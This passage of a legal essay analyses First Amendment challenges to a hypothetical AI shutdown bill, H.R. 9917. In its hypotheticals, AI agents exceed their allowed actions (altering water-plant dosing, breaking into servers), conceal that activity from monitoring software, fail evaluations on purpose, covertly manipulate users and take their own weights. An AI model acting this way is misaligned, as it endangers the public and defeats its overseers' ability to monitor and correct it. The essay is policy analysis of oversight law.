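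Lu's distinction between looking inside a customer's work and recording facts about it is more useful for a shutdown law. A data centre can cut the power or cancel an account without reading the customer's data, so a duty to be able to do either would avoid most of the objection. The duty in H.R. 9917 to be able to suspend a "use pattern" might not, if a company could recognise the pattern only by reading data it had promised not to read.

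The bill's incident reports raise the other problem, because a developer would have to tell the government when its model had concealed an "intention" or pursued a goal that nobody intended, and its engineers might disagree about whether that had happened. Congress could make this easier by asking for logs and a description of events, and letting the government decide whether they show either behavior. The duty to tell users about a shutdown order is easier to defend because the notice would state a simple fact.

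### The bare duty to build

Suppose H.R. 9917 becomes law, the Secretary issues the rules, and a developer challenges the duty itself before any incident has happened. Under the bill, only challenges to orders go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so this case would probably start in a federal trial court, perhaps in California. The bill also lets the Attorney General sue a company that breaks the rules, and the company could then raise the First Amendment as a defence.

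The court would first ask whether the First Amendment applies. The government would argue that an off switch is equipment. The developer would compare the shutdown law to Minnesota's tax on paper and ink, because the law covers only AI systems, many of which exist to produce text. The comparison is reasonable, and a cautious court would probably assume that the First Amendment applies.

The duty would be content-neutral, because H.R. 9917 selects companies by computing cost and revenue, neither of which depends on what a model says. Courts would therefore apply intermediate scrutiny. The government could point to the 2026 break-ins as evidence of a real danger, and the burden on speech would be tiny, since the model would still answer every question it answered before.

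The government could defend this duty more easily than it could defend any order. The weakest part of its case is the yearly revision of the definitions, in which the Secretary must consider whether a company's work could advance chemical or biological capabilities. Mark and Scher accept that instructions for making a bioweapon would still count as speech. If the Secretary extended the duty to smaller models because of the scientific subjects they can explain, the developer could argue that the duty had become content-based.

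### An order after a model causes deaths

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent controls chemical dosing at several water plants. It changes a setting its operator never meant it to change, and twelve people die. The Secretary then orders the developer to stop inference.

Under *Arcara*, the bookshop case, a court might hold that the First Amendment requires no scrutiny, because dosing a water supply expresses nothing. Even if the court applied intermediate scrutiny because the bill, unlike the law in *Arcara*, covers only AI, the government would have a good case. It would be responding to deaths that had already happened, so it would rely less on predictions than Congress did with TikTok.

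If the twelve victims had instead followed a chatbot's bad advice about combining medicines, it would be unclear whether the bill covered the case, because it refers to the "conduct" of a system and doesn't specify whether an answer counts. Barthold jokes about treating speech as a defective product, "When a book binding explodes, call me." The water plant case is like the exploding binding, while the medical advice is like the book's text.

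The government could argue that it would stop any model that killed ten people, whatever the subject. The Supreme Court faced a similar argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a ban on supporting terrorist groups. The challengers wanted to train such groups to resolve disputes peacefully. Because this support consisted of communicating a message, the justices applied a stricter test than the one from *O'Brien*, but they still upheld the ban. An order based on lethal advice could therefore survive, but the government would have to meet the stricter test.

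The scope of the order matters in both versions. Stopping all inference would cut off students and programmers who have nothing to do with water plants, when disconnecting the agent from the plants might be enough. A wider order makes sense if the same fault could appear elsewhere and engineers don't yet know its cause. Users would be less burdened if they could switch to an earlier version or a competitor's model.

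This order is strongest in the first days after a physical accident, if it covers only what the fault might affect. It is weakest if the deaths resulted from what the model told people and the Secretary keeps the whole model shut down long after the developer has fixed the problem.

### An order because a model hid a capability

H.R. 9917 also allows an order when a system conceals a capability from a monitoring mechanism, even if nobody has been hurt. The bill excludes structured testing, so a model that deliberately fails a hacking test during an evaluation would not trigger the power. Suppose instead that a programming agent in ordinary use finds a way into other companies' servers but reports only routine work to the software that monitors it. An engineer notices the mismatch, and the Secretary orders the model shut down.

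The developer's claim of editorial choice is weak here, because it can hardly say it chose messages that deceived its own monitors. No human audience was waiting for those reports either. But the order would also stop the model's conversations with everyone else, so a court might still apply the First Amendment to protect those users.

The developer might argue that the order is content-based because officials would have to read the agent's reports to establish that it had hidden something. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about billboards, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a rule is content-based whenever someone must read the words to apply it. The Secretary would be objecting to the agent's evasion of its monitors, whatever subject it wrote about, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply.

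The government would then have to show that the danger justified the remedy, which is difficult when no harm has occurred. Courts have let Congress act on reasonable predictions, but they defer less to an official. Mark and Scher warn that some judges may find the risk of losing control of an AI too abstract. They expect the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons to persuade those judges more easily. An ability to break into servers is fairly concrete, but a court might still ask why the Secretary did not just disable the agent's internet access.

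Because this order is meant to prevent future harm, the developer would also call it a prior restraint. If a court agreed and applied the test from the 1971 newspaper case, the government would have to prove that letting the model run would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Very few orders could meet that standard. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information.

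Licensing systems that restrict speech face more manageable requirements, which Mark and Scher list as clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government. H.R. 9917 would fall well short on all of these except access to a judge, and it does not explicitly put the burden of proof on the government. Courts do not require all these safeguards for a content-neutral rule, but adding them would make any order easier to defend.

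The case for this order is strongest if the hidden ability is dangerous and the Secretary disables only that ability, and weakest if the order targets a hidden opinion. The bill covers a concealed "intention" as well as a capability, so it might cover a chatbot that presented itself as neutral while steering users towards one political party. Shutting the chatbot down for that reason would raise the question about covert manipulation that the Supreme Court avoided in the TikTok case, and this time the government would have no data-security argument to rely on instead.

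### An order suspending accounts for breaking terms of service

A company that must be able to suspend accounts for breaking its terms of service does not have to suspend every account that the Secretary names. A compulsory order still requires a covered incident, so the Secretary could not lawfully order a company to suspend users just for breaking its rules.

An incident could provide the opportunity, though. Suppose an agent working for a political campaign obtains its own weights without permission. The Secretary orders the developer to suspend the campaign's account, along with 400 others that have broken the developer's rule against political campaigning. Only the first suspension has an obvious connection to the incident, so the D.C. Circuit could reject the other 400 as disproportionate without discussing the First Amendment.

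If the judges reached the First Amendment, the government would probably lose. A private company may forbid campaigning on its service, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. But once an official orders the company to enforce that rule, the government is punishing people for what they wrote. The order would be content-based, so it would have to pass strict scrutiny. If the Secretary had chosen only accounts that supported the opposition, it would be hard to imagine any court upholding the order.

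Developers' rules restrict much speech that the government could not ban. Barthold notes, for example, that AI companies try to stop their models from promoting hate speech, much of which is legal in the United States. Officials with the power to enforce terms of service could therefore enforce many restrictions that Congress never voted on and could not have passed.

The same power is easy to defend when breaking the rule is also a crime. An order suspending accounts that were guessing passwords or sending malicious software would target unlawful conduct and leave other users alone. Even then, the suspension should last no longer than necessary. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept convicted sex offenders off social media, because it restricted far more speech than its purpose required. A suspension order differs from that law because the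 user could open an account with another developer. Thayer would distinguish the case by saying that nobody petitions a representative through a chatbot, but that distinction is weaker because people do use chatbots to draft petitions.

The Secretary might also avoid a formal order and send the company a list of accounts. A company that faced large daily penalties for other violations might suspend those accounts to stay on good terms with its regulator. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. But a suspended user would have to find out about the list before relying on that ruling, and the bill's secrecy clause could make it difficult to find out. Congress could remove much of the problem by deleting the reference to terms of service, since the clause containing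 it already covers violations of law.
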